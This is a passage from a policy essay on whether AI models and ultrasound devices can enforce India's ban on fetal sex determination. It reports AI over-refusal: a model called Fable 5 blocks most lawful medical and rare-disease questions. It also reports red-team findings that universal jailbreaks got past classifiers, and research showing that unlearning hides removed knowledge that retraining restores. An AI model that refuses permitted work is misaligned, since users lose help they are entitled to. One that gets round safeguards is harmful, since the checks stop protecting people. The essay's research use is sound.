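The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design again, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. As for security, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the chance of finding at most one by luck at that rate would be about one in nine. Experts working outside the reward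 programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

These tests set a lower bar for refusal training than India's ban would. Someone making a weapon needs several long, accurate answers, and jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. A family trying to get around the ban needs only one correct word, so an attack that fell short of Cunningham and colleagues' standard for a serious vulnerability could still work.

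The refusal rates are also shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so a low overall rate can hide a much higher one among questions about biology or chemistry. Suppose that 1% of questions are about those subjects and that every refusal falls among them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean refusing 5% of those questions.

### Refusals of lawful medical questions

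Something similar happened on a larger scale when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 42% of questions about tissue slides, and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text-only set. Fable 5 refused few questions in the two sets of radiology images, which are the closest of the eight to fetal scans.

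Fable 5 could usually answer the questions correctly. It got 96.6% of the licensing questions right when it responded, and all three other models correctly answered most of the questions it missed. Rewording the rare-disease cases to remove the clinical setting made little difference, as Fable 5 still refused 91% of those it had refused before. Its refusals were also not entirely consistent, since it answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases and refused the other.

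Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from the outside what caused this. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gave a likely explanation. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and it needed more time to make the classifier precise. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks in its own products by about 85%. Anthropic acknowledges on a help page that the classifiers on later versions, including Fable 5.2, still produce false positives.

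When Anthropic's products block a question, they normally send it to a less capable Claude model, so most users still get an answer. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, where no other model answered their blocked questions.

Most models refuse ordinary medical questions far less often. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused no questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, so a company that checks its safeguards only in English may miss problems in other languages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused ten of 610 mental-health conversations, Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Too few refusals can also be a problem. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 medical answers and reports that even potentially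 hazardous questions triggered none.

Models refuse harmless questions much more often when the questions resemble harmful ones. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rewrite harmful health prompts as harmless ones that looked similar. It kept 31,920 that at least four of seven moderation programs classified as harmless. Of the hardest 1,000, GPT-5 refused 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 50%, and the Chinese model Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

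Those percentages exaggerate the problem, because the hardest set contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models had already refused. Some of the refusals also seem reasonable. One supposedly harmless prompt asks how to alter the colours in skin images to support a false story about a pigmented growth, and a careful doctor might decline that too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model can look well calibrated on one such benchmark and refuse far too much on another.

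Qwen-Max's low rate had a drawback, since it also refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5, Gemini or Llama. But strict models don't always frustrate lawful users. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions to a care robot and found no significant correlation between how often a model refused harmless instructions and how often it followed harmful ones. Developers can therefore improve on both measures at once, at least when the wording of an instruction shows whether it is harmful.

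### The same question in Leeds and Lucknow

The wording of a request to identify fetal sex often doesn't show whether a model should refuse it. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, but parents in most countries may lawfully ask whether a scan shows a boy or a girl. Training a model to refuse every such request would extend India's restriction to users everywhere, while training it to answer every one would disregard that restriction even in India.

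The user's location helps but doesn't settle every case. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports that wealthy Indians have travelled to countries where sex determination is legal, such as Thailand, to get the test. A filter for users in India would not stop a couple who upload their scan from a hotel in Bangkok, even though they may be planning the kind of abortion that the Indian ban is meant to prevent.

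Some people in India also have a medical reason to know a fetus's sex. Nyaaya's *When are prenatal diagnostic procedures permitted?*, a plain-language guide to Indian law, lists sex-linked genetic disease among the conditions that doctors may test for. The woman must consent in writing and meet at least one further requirement, such as being over 35 or having had two or more miscarriages. A doctor can check her records, but a model usually can't verify a user's claim that haemophilia runs in the family.

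Even a laboratory with the full medical history can find the rule hard to apply. *Conveying the status of a female DMD carrier foetus* (Goyal and Suman, 2019) discusses a couple whose son had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A boy who inherits the faulty gene gets the disease, while a girl who inherits it is a carrier, usually without symptoms. A laboratory tested the couple's next pregnancy and found a carrier girl. It told them that the fetus was normal and did not have the disease, but refused to say whether it was a carrier, because only girls can be carriers. The couple wanted to end the pregnancy if the fetus was a carrier.

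The PCPNDT Act allows doctors to report a disease but does not mention carriers. Goyal and Suman want Parliament to allow disclosure in such cases. Until it does, anyone writing a model's policy has to choose between withholding medical information and revealing the fetus's sex.

The case also shows that a refusal can reveal the answer. Suppose a model reports genetic results freely but declines whenever the fetus is a carrier. Parents who notice the pattern will know that a refusal means the fetus is a girl. To avoid revealing the sex, the model would have to refuse to discuss carrier status for every fetus.

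Developers could test for such mistakes by writing questions based on Indian law. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) did this for Australia's rules on mental health care and found that models' refusal rates were a poor guide to how ethically they behaved. An Indian version would need lawful and unlawful variants of the same request, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

### A million questions about fetal scans

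A filter can be very accurate and still block mostly lawful questions if unlawful ones are rare. Suppose that people ask a model a million questions about fetal scans and that 1,000 of them are unlawful. A filter catches 95% of the unlawful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

unlawful questions stopped = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

lawful questions blocked = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

The filter blocks more than ten lawful questions for every unlawful one it stops, and 50 unlawful ones still get through. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals in biology research, argues that a refusal rate alone can rank models wrongly, and uses a common measure of accuracy called Youden's J. In its usual form, J is the share of harmful requests that a system stops minus the share of harmless ones it blocks, so a model that refuses everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This filter's score is nearly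 perfect, at 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94, but J does not account for how rare the unlawful questions are.

To block no more lawful questions than unlawful ones, the filter would have to cut its error rate on lawful questions from 1% to about 0.095%. The company could also apply the filter only in India. If 100,000 of the questions come from there, including all the unlawful ones, the filter would wrongly block 990 lawful questions instead of 9,990.

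Under Anderljung and Hazell's test, the worldwide filter is worth having only if the average unlawful answer does more than 10.5 times as much harm as the average lawful answer does good (9,990 ÷ 950). The threshold is lower if people whose questions the filter blocks still get something useful, such as a description of everything in the scan except the sex.

The assumed accuracy is probably too high, because a filter that reads only the conversation can't distinguish a couple in Leeds from a couple in Lucknow who ask the same thing. If 300,000 of the lawful questions ask for the sex in the same words as the unlawful ones, a filter that stops 95% of the unlawful questions would also block about 285,000 of those lawful ones. Better training can't fix this because the missing information is about the user, so the company would have to get it another way, such as by checking identities or licences.

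### How a model's refusal differs from a doctor's

A doctor knows the patient and the location and is personally accountable for each decision but, unlike a model, can take a bribe. One man told The Quint that he had paid 50,000 rupees, at least 25 times the normal price, for a scan that revealed the fetus's sex.

Doctors also make mistakes independently of one another. If one radiologist is too cautious and refuses to explain a lawful finding, the patient can ask another. An error in a model's policy affects everyone who uses that model, as when Fable 5 refused nearly every rare-disease case that Okonkwo and colleagues gave it. A model that erred in the other direction would disclose the sex of fetuses just as consistently.

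On the other hand, a company can correct such an error everywhere at once, and faster than India could retrain all its radiologists. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained the classifier about two months after launching Fable 5.

A model's refusals are also much easier to check than a professional's, because officials don't need to send in a pregnant decoy. They could give a commercial model thousands of scans and differently worded requests, count the disclosures, and repeat the test after every update.

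Such a test applies only to the version the company runs, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

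## Experiments on removing a capability from a model or a device

In February 2026 Bharadwaj KSS, the founder of an Indian company that develops AI for X-rays and other scans, said of AI systems, "You cannot extract something that it has not been designed to reveal." South First quoted him in *When ultrasounds go 8K, India’s sex-selection ban faces new test*, an article about software that sharpens fetal scans into lifelike portraits. If he is right, a developer could uphold India's ban by building a model that cannot tell the sex of a fetus, instead of relying on a model to refuse to say.

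In the same interview he conceded that a model trained on foreign collections of scans "may technically know how to identify gender". He was therefore describing a limit on a system's output, which may leave the ability in place. That limit can hold for a narrow program whose only output is the length of a thigh bone, because its user can't get anything else from it. But a general-purpose model answers in free text and picks up abilities that nobody planned. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on English documents that contained occasional scraps of French, and it learned some basic French from them.

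No one seems to have published an experiment on removing the ability to recognise fetal sex from a general-purpose model. The best evidence comes from attempts to remove medical knowledge and knowledge of weapons-related biology.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, varying mainly what they removed from the training text. They wanted to keep the models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure that ignorance safely, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of exam questions on related but fairly harmless subjects, such as the viruses that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

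Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of technical terms, which another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents pass this way.
2. A classifier, which reads the remaining documents and discards those that it scores as too close to the forbidden subject.

The second stage, a classifier, keeps harmless text that the blocklist would remove. In the last phase of training, which used more scientific material, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

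It was hard to tell whether the models were really ignorant, because always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of common sense, reading comprehension, and subjects such as law and history.

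O'Brien and colleagues then measured how well this ignorance lasted through further training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps (updates to the model's parameters). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The table compares them with models protected by circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity.

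| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | No forbidden knowledge came back | The safeguard soon failed |
| Further training on the forbidden subject | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | The model used it | The model mostly could not use it |
| Further training and a passage in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

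The third row shows the main weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an ordinary reader could answer only with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Combining the two methods corrects this weakness, but the combination also failed the last test.

The 10,000 steps of training took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be finding good training text, since making the WMDP questions and documents reportedly cost over $200,000.

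That obstacle hardly exists for fetal sex. Borundiya and colleagues, who built the masking system described below, collected their thousand images from public pregnancy forums. Information in the prompt could also be a bigger problem, because a user might supply a few labelled pictures instead of a scientific abstract, and recognising one body part probably takes less explanation than virology does. Nobody seems to have tested how much a model could learn about scans from such pictures.

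The experiment also tested only fairly small, text-only models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in few documents. Filtering has been worse at removing general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of discarding a whole document over a few sentences. A newspaper story about farming that mentions salmonella once could lose that phrase and keep the rest. One version of the method keeps the filtered tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker.

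Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medicine while keeping biology. When they blanked out individual tokens in the data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

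The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

However, the models still answered common health questions without the knowledge to do so, often producing fluent nonsense such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". A model that had lost the ability to read fetal scans might also confidently guess the sex, so the developer would still have to train it to refuse.

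Filtering tokens seems to make it easier to train a model to refuse questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more of the other questions. They think it had learned to separate what it had seen in training from what it had not. But filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling one part of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed all knowledge of fetal scans could probably get a model to refuse every question about them, but would have trouble getting it to refuse only the unlawful ones.

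The results also depend on how accurately the filter labels each token. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, even small increases made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a forbidden skill from the few examples the filter misses.

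### How unlearning hid what it was meant to remove

Filtering is no help to a developer who has already trained a model. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge afterwards. The best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next:

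1. The developer collects one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain.
2. The altered model reads the texts to forget. Training pushes its activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random pattern, so that later layers receive noise.
3. The altered model and an untouched copy both read the texts to retain. Training penalises any difference between their activations.
4. The method repeats this, changing the parameters of only a few layers, until both goals are reasonably well met.

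In simplified form, training minimises this quantity:

loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the altered model's activations, h₀ is the original's, u is the random pattern and c is its strength. A larger α gives more weight to keeping useful knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower a model's score on WMDP-Bio without greatly lowering its score on a test of general knowledge.

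A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer retrieves it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish the two. Under their strict definition of removal, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its parameters would not be predictably different had the founding year been 1949. In the notation of information theory, the condition is I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer and U(θ) is the model's parameters after unlearning.

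Nobody can check that condition directly, so they approximated it. They took sets of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so any it got right beyond guessing must have survived the unlearning. Their measure was:

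recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three kinds of unlearning that Deeb and Roger tested, including RMU. These results are for versions of the methods that kept nearly all of the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger conclude that unlearning had mostly hidden the information.

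The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 75% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 66%, for a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has kept 41 of the original's 50 points above chance, or 82%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 33%. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge survived.

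Researchers also found signs that unlearning looks more thorough when a model is first taught made-up facts that are then removed. Tests of that kind may therefore make a method look more effective than it is. For a skill added late in training, a developer can more simply go back to a copy of the model saved before the skill was added.

The developers had altered these models to stop them from revealing certain facts, but the facts were still recoverable. This is fairly direct evidence against Bharadwaj's claim as it applies to general models.

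### Starting again from a cleaner model

Later methods mostly try to avoid removing knowledge from a finished model. One method distils the model after unlearning, by training a new model to imitate its answers. The old model may still hold the forbidden knowledge in its parameters, but if its answers don't express that knowledge, the new model has little chance to learn it. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and tested them with at most 500 steps of retraining. Distillation also loses much of the appeal of unlearning, because the developer has to train a model again.

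Cloud and colleagues proposed another method, gradient routing, in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed it further in 2025. During training, text on the forbidden subject changes only a part of the model that the developer has set aside, and the developer later deletes that part. Rathi and Radford note that this might handle labelling errors better than filtering does, because once a subject has begun to be stored in one part of the model, what the model learns from unlabelled text about it may be stored there too. If a skill has lawful uses, a developer could in principle keep the model both with and without that part, and give doctors the complete version.

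Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much medical text it took to retrain each of their largest models to the level of an unfiltered one. The model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, and the one trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size, so it may compare even less well with filtering on models many times larger than these.

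So developers can make a model lack knowledge rather than just withhold it, at least when the model is small and the subject is broad. None of these experiments removed a skill as narrow as recognising the sex of a fetus while keeping the model's knowledge of the rest of fetal anatomy.

### Covering part of the picture

An ultrasound machine can hide the sex of a fetus by covering the relevant part of the image, which does not require removing any learned information. In 2021 Borundiya and colleagues built software to do this during a live scan. They wanted to let more people use ultrasound while keeping the sex from everyone except an authorised doctor.

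The software is an object detector, the type of program that draws boxes around cars or faces in a photograph. This one looks for two views in which the genitals are visible and covers them. The researchers used 1,011 images from pregnancy forums, which showed one of the two views, and 2,609 from a published collection, which showed other anatomy, for a total of 3,620. They drew every box as a square so that its shape would not reveal the sex. A model that declines to discuss carrier status only for girls reveals the sex by declining.

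At its best setting, the detector had an F1 score of 92%, which combines the share of its masks that were correct with the share of genital views it found. At a slightly different setting, about 96% of the masks were correct, but the detector missed one genital view in seven.

A specialist also examined 100 images processed by the masking software and could tell the sex in five. In all five, the software had failed to draw a mask. Every correctly placed mask hid the sex, so the remaining problem is views that the software fails to mask.

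Missed views matter more in video, where one clear frame is enough. Suppose that the genitals are in view for two seconds at 30 frames a second, and that the software misses 5% of frames independently:

chance of masking all 60 frames = 0.95^60 ≈ 5%

Borundiya and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping a mask in place while the next frames looked similar. This cut missed frames by 85% in four sections of video. In the example, the share of missed frames would fall to 0.75%, and the chance of masking all 60 would rise to about 64%. Anyone with a recording would still have a better than one-in-three chance of finding an uncovered frame. Real misses probably come in runs, which would make a completely masked clip more likely than estimated but the gaps harder for the software to bridge.

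The test was easier than scanning in a clinic would be. The researchers kept only sharp, high-quality pictures from the forums. They also left out the published collection's images of the thigh bone, because some show the genitals. But doctors routinely measure that bone to check growth, and Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, a radiologist, told South First that the probe sometimes comes close to the genital area when he measures it. The software's performance at one of the riskiest moments of an ordinary scan is therefore unknown. Borundiya and colleagues say their results are only a demonstration and don't predict how the system would perform in practice.

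They describe an earlier system that hid the whole frame whenever the genital region appeared. Lakra and colleagues trained it in 2019 on scans of 50 women between 12 and 20 weeks pregnant, and its F1 score was about 70%. The two scores come from different tasks, but this one may be lower partly because the system used real scans instead of selected pictures.

A mask also hides only the parts of the image that a person would look at to tell the sex. A model might find other clues elsewhere, such as small differences in size, and the specialist's test could not have detected this.

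### Who would use a masking machine

ThePrint's *Ultrasound that doesn’t reveal sex of foetus in the works* reports that the Association of Healthcare Providers of India, a private-hospital group that says it represents nearly 15,000 hospitals, approached leading ultrasound makers about software that masks the sex of the foetus. Its director general, Girdhar Gyani, argued that with it, trained technicians could do scans in small towns and villages that have no radiologist. A hospital executive said that attempts to exempt ultrasound centres that don't scan pregnancies had failed, and hoped that masking would make officials less worried about letting the machines spread. One Delhi radiologist estimated that only about a tenth of ultrasound scans are of pregnancies.

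The proposal would probably do more to improve access than to reduce sex selection. A doctor who wants to sell a sex test would not choose a masking machine. The unregistered portable scanners that Mishra and Jain traced to online sales would still show everything, and so would the machines already in clinics unless the state made their owners replace or update them. A mask would mostly constrain people who would not have broken the law anyway, or who might have done so only because the image was in front of them.

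India limits who may use an ultrasound probe partly because anyone who learns to use one can look for the sex of a fetus. If the machine reliably hid the sex, the government could let a village health worker scan without trusting that person not to reveal it. The government would have to amend the rules on who may operate the machines, and it would need better evidence than four sections of video.

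The mask would also have to be hard to remove. If software covers the image after the machine has made it, the machine still holds an uncovered version, and a technician with access to that version could bypass the mask. The detector creates a smaller risk, because a program that finds the genitals to hide them could also pick out the frames that show them best.

### Probes that cannot see deep enough

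A physical limit would be harder to bypass than a software mask. Parth Sharma, a community physician, and Senthil Kumar A.R., a radiologist, proposed one in *Revisiting India's ultrasound laws*, a June 2026 article in The Hindu (reproduced in the *Daily News Bulletin*, 2026, a press digest from NIHFW, a government institute). They want the law to let health workers use high-frequency linear probes outside registered clinics. Doctors use these probes to examine tissue close to the skin, such as a breast.

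One paper begins with the case of a 45-year-old woman in rural Assam, called Janki in the text. She came to a health camp with a lump in her breast, and the doctor told her to go to a cancer hospital two hours away. She felt no pain and had nobody to go with her, so she stayed at home. Three months later she arrived at the hospital with advanced cancer, and she died within six months of the diagnosis. A portable ultrasound scan at the camp might have changed her mind or shown how urgent the case was, but India's PCPNDT Act makes it an offence to take an ultrasound machine outside its registered premises.

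Sharma and Kumar say that such probes cannot be used to determine the sex of a fetus. The reason is that body tissue absorbs high-pitched sound faster than low-pitched sound. A textbook rule of thumb puts the loss at about half a decibel per centimetre for each megahertz of frequency:

loss in decibels ≈ 0.5 × frequency in megahertz × distance travelled in centimetres

If a fetus lies 8 cm below the skin, the sound travels 16 cm there and back. At 3.5 megahertz, a typical frequency for scanning a pregnancy, absorption reduces the sound's power by 28 decibels, to about one 600th. At 12 megahertz, it reduces the power by 96 decibels, to about one four-billionth.

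The difference is enormous, but it is one of degree. A fetus may lie nearer the surface in a slim woman, and some linear probes also work at lower frequencies, so it is probably too strong to say "cannot" of every probe of this type. A safe exemption would specify a minimum frequency or a maximum depth, and officials would need to test each model. It would also have to cover the rest of the machine, because many machines accept several probes and a user could swap an exempt probe for one that isn't. A handheld device with a single built-in probe avoids this problem.

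Such an exemption would resemble the one ophthalmologists already have. It would not help pregnant women in villages, who need a probe that can image a fetus.

Sharma and Kumar's other proposal might help them. They want the Act to provide for AI systems designed so that nobody can use them to determine or disclose the sex of a fetus. Some systems can produce a report without displaying or storing the full image. In a pilot study they cite, people with minimal training scanned breast lumps with portable machines, and the AI flagged every confirmed cancer. Similarly, a health worker could make a blind sweep of a pregnant woman's abdomen with a device that shows only the age of the fetus.

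Bharadwaj's claim is most nearly correct for this kind of system. The model may have learned something about fetal sex, but a user who sees only a number of weeks cannot ask for it. The protection would fail if someone copied the recording and gave it to another model, so the designer would have to make the device delete its images. Doctors would then have no images to use if they later wanted to check the device's work.

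### Why it is hard to remove only the forbidden skill

To tell the sex of a fetus, a model has to find the right part of the image, recognise the anatomy and know how male and female bodies differ. No developer could remove that knowledge of sex differences from a general-purpose model, which needs it to answer ordinary biology questions. The developer would have to remove the ability to read the image instead, but doctors use the same ability to check that the genitals and nearby organs have formed normally.

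Filtering was easier in these experiments than it would be for fetal ultrasound images. Medicine and biology overlap, but each has a large vocabulary of its own, and Rathi and Radford still found a small loss in biology near the boundary. O'Brien and colleagues looked for side effects mainly in subjects such as law and common sense, which are far from virology. In a fetus, the genital region is a few centimetres from the thigh bone and the bladder, and often appears in the same image. A filter that removed every image showing it would also remove many that a model needs for measuring growth.

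Developers could try unlearning instead, but overlapping knowledge is a problem there too. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing a model's activations indiscriminately, when the same activations can carry both harmful and harmless knowledge. It proposes disturbing only selected features. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, focuses on cases where the material to forget overlaps with the material to retain. Both papers deal with text, and neither shows whether a model that reads images could lose the ability to identify a fetus's sex while keeping its knowledge of the rest of the anatomy.

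O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between rare facts and general tendencies suggests mixed results. Scans labelled with fetal sex are fairly rare in public data, so leaving them out might prevent a small model from learning to identify fetal sex. A large model might still work it out from ordinary anatomy and other ultrasound images, much as GPT-2 picked up French. Researchers could settle this by training two models that differ only in whether their data included such scans, then testing both on fetal sex and on the rest of the examination.

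Removing the skill completely would also deny it to doctors, who may lawfully determine a fetus's sex when looking for sex-linked disease. K. Prabhakar Reddy, a past president of India's radiology association, told South First that when a disorder of sexual development makes the sex medically important, radiologists have a legal and ethical duty to inform the gynaecologist. If a fetus has ambiguous genitalia, doctors need to see the region that a mask would cover, and a model that had lost the skill could not help them plan treatment.

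A developer could remove all of a general-purpose model's ability to read fetal scans, which would be much easier to do well than a narrow removal. Patients would have lost little in 2025, when general-purpose models still read such scans poorly. The loss grows as models improve, and it would affect parents everywhere.

Both groups of researchers instead suggest giving trusted users more access than the public. Rathi and Radford would offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that a developer could restore the missing material with fairly little compute and without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use information in the prompt, which could become an advantage. A company could give everyone the same filtered model but keep the sensitive material in a separate library that only trusted users could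 access.

Borundiya and colleagues also intended their masking system to let authorised doctors see what the mask hides from others. In India, a radiologist could then uncover the image for a family with haemophilia, but also for a family that had paid, so the state would still need a record of each uncovering and a way to check the reason.

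## What restrictions on access have done in practice

Indian regulators have apparently kept diagnostic AI for ultrasound off the market altogether. In 2026 the leading American developers restricted some of their own models, mainly because those models had become good at breaking into computers. The American cases don't involve fetal scans, but there are much better records of what happened after the restrictions.

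### India's bar on AI for ultrasound

Bharadwaj's company develops AI for X-rays, CT scans and MRI, but not for ultrasound. He told South First that the company had explored ultrasound, but regulators had been very clear that "it is not allowed at all right now." He attributed this to the PCPNDT Act.

The Act doesn't mention AI, though, and neither the health ministry nor the device regulator seems to have published an order against it. The evidence comes from South First, which relied on one developer and two radiologists. Regulators may simply be declining to approve such products. They can do this because companies now need permission from the Drugs Controller General of India before selling ultrasound equipment, according to Medical Dialogues.

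The exception is image enhancement software, which turns fetal scans into "8K" portraits. Vendors design it to work on the face, hands and upper body, and South First reports that central authorities approved it on that basis.

The restriction is odd because it permits software that mostly makes keepsakes and forbids software that would look for disease. South First reports that enhancement also helps radiologists find abnormalities. But software that fills gaps in a scan using thousands of others might show a cleft lip as a normal one.

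The diagnostic tools could help doctors find heart defects, skeletal problems and defects of the spine earlier, and could bring something like a specialist's reading to rural clinics. India is short of specialists. ThePrint counts roughly 20,500 radiologists and puts the rate at one per 100,000 people, against one per 10,000 in the United States. (In a country of 1.4 billion, 20,500 is closer to one per 70,000, which is still a seventh of the American rate.)

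Nobody seems to have counted the patients harmed by these restrictions. For a rough sense of scale, about one baby in a hundred has a heart defect, and India has around 23 million births a year, so about 230,000 babies a year have one. If AI helped doctors find defects before birth that they now miss in 1% of these babies, 2,300 families a year could plan to deliver near a hospital that operates on newborns.

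As Bharadwaj describes it, the ban also covers ultrasound of every part of the body, though a breast scan can't show a fetus. Sharma and Kumar's proposals would allow two AI tools, one for breast lumps and one for dating pregnancies, but regulators would have to change their minds about both.

The bar seems to prevent little in return. Registered radiologists can already see a fetus's sex, so they would learn nothing new about it from approved software. The people who lack that skill are unqualified operators with unregistered machines, and they don't buy approved medical devices. The best argument for the bar is that approved software might not stay in clinics. A program that guided an untrained operator to the right view would be useful to these people, and it could reach them the way second-hand scanners do. That is a reason to keep out guidance software for pregnancy scans, but a weak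 reason to keep out other software.

The bar applies when somebody tries to sell a medical product, so it doesn't stop a couple from showing a saved image to a general-purpose chatbot. Their main obstacle is that the clinic chooses which images they get. Zeeshan Ali, the radiologist who described measuring the thigh bone, says he and his colleagues make sure no printed image they give patients includes the genitals. A chatbot could probably do little with an image of the face.

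### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, counts 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 more organisations. Anthropic supplied $100 million in usage credits. It did not expect the restriction to hold for long, warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (Platformer, *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

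Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests, and its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic limited it to a small group of cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with added classifiers, and anyone can use it. When somebody asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general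 use* (2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to company figures reported by SecurityBrief Asia. The people affected were mostly in a few fields, such as biology, where the classifiers at first blocked almost every query.

Passing a request to a weaker model is safe only if the weaker model can't do the task. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 couldn't complete the dangerous cyber requests. Telling the sex of a fetus from one clear picture is much easier, and an older model may well be able to do it. A company that copied this design for fetal scans would need a fallback model that refuses these requests or can't read images.

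### Eighteen days of export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the country. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

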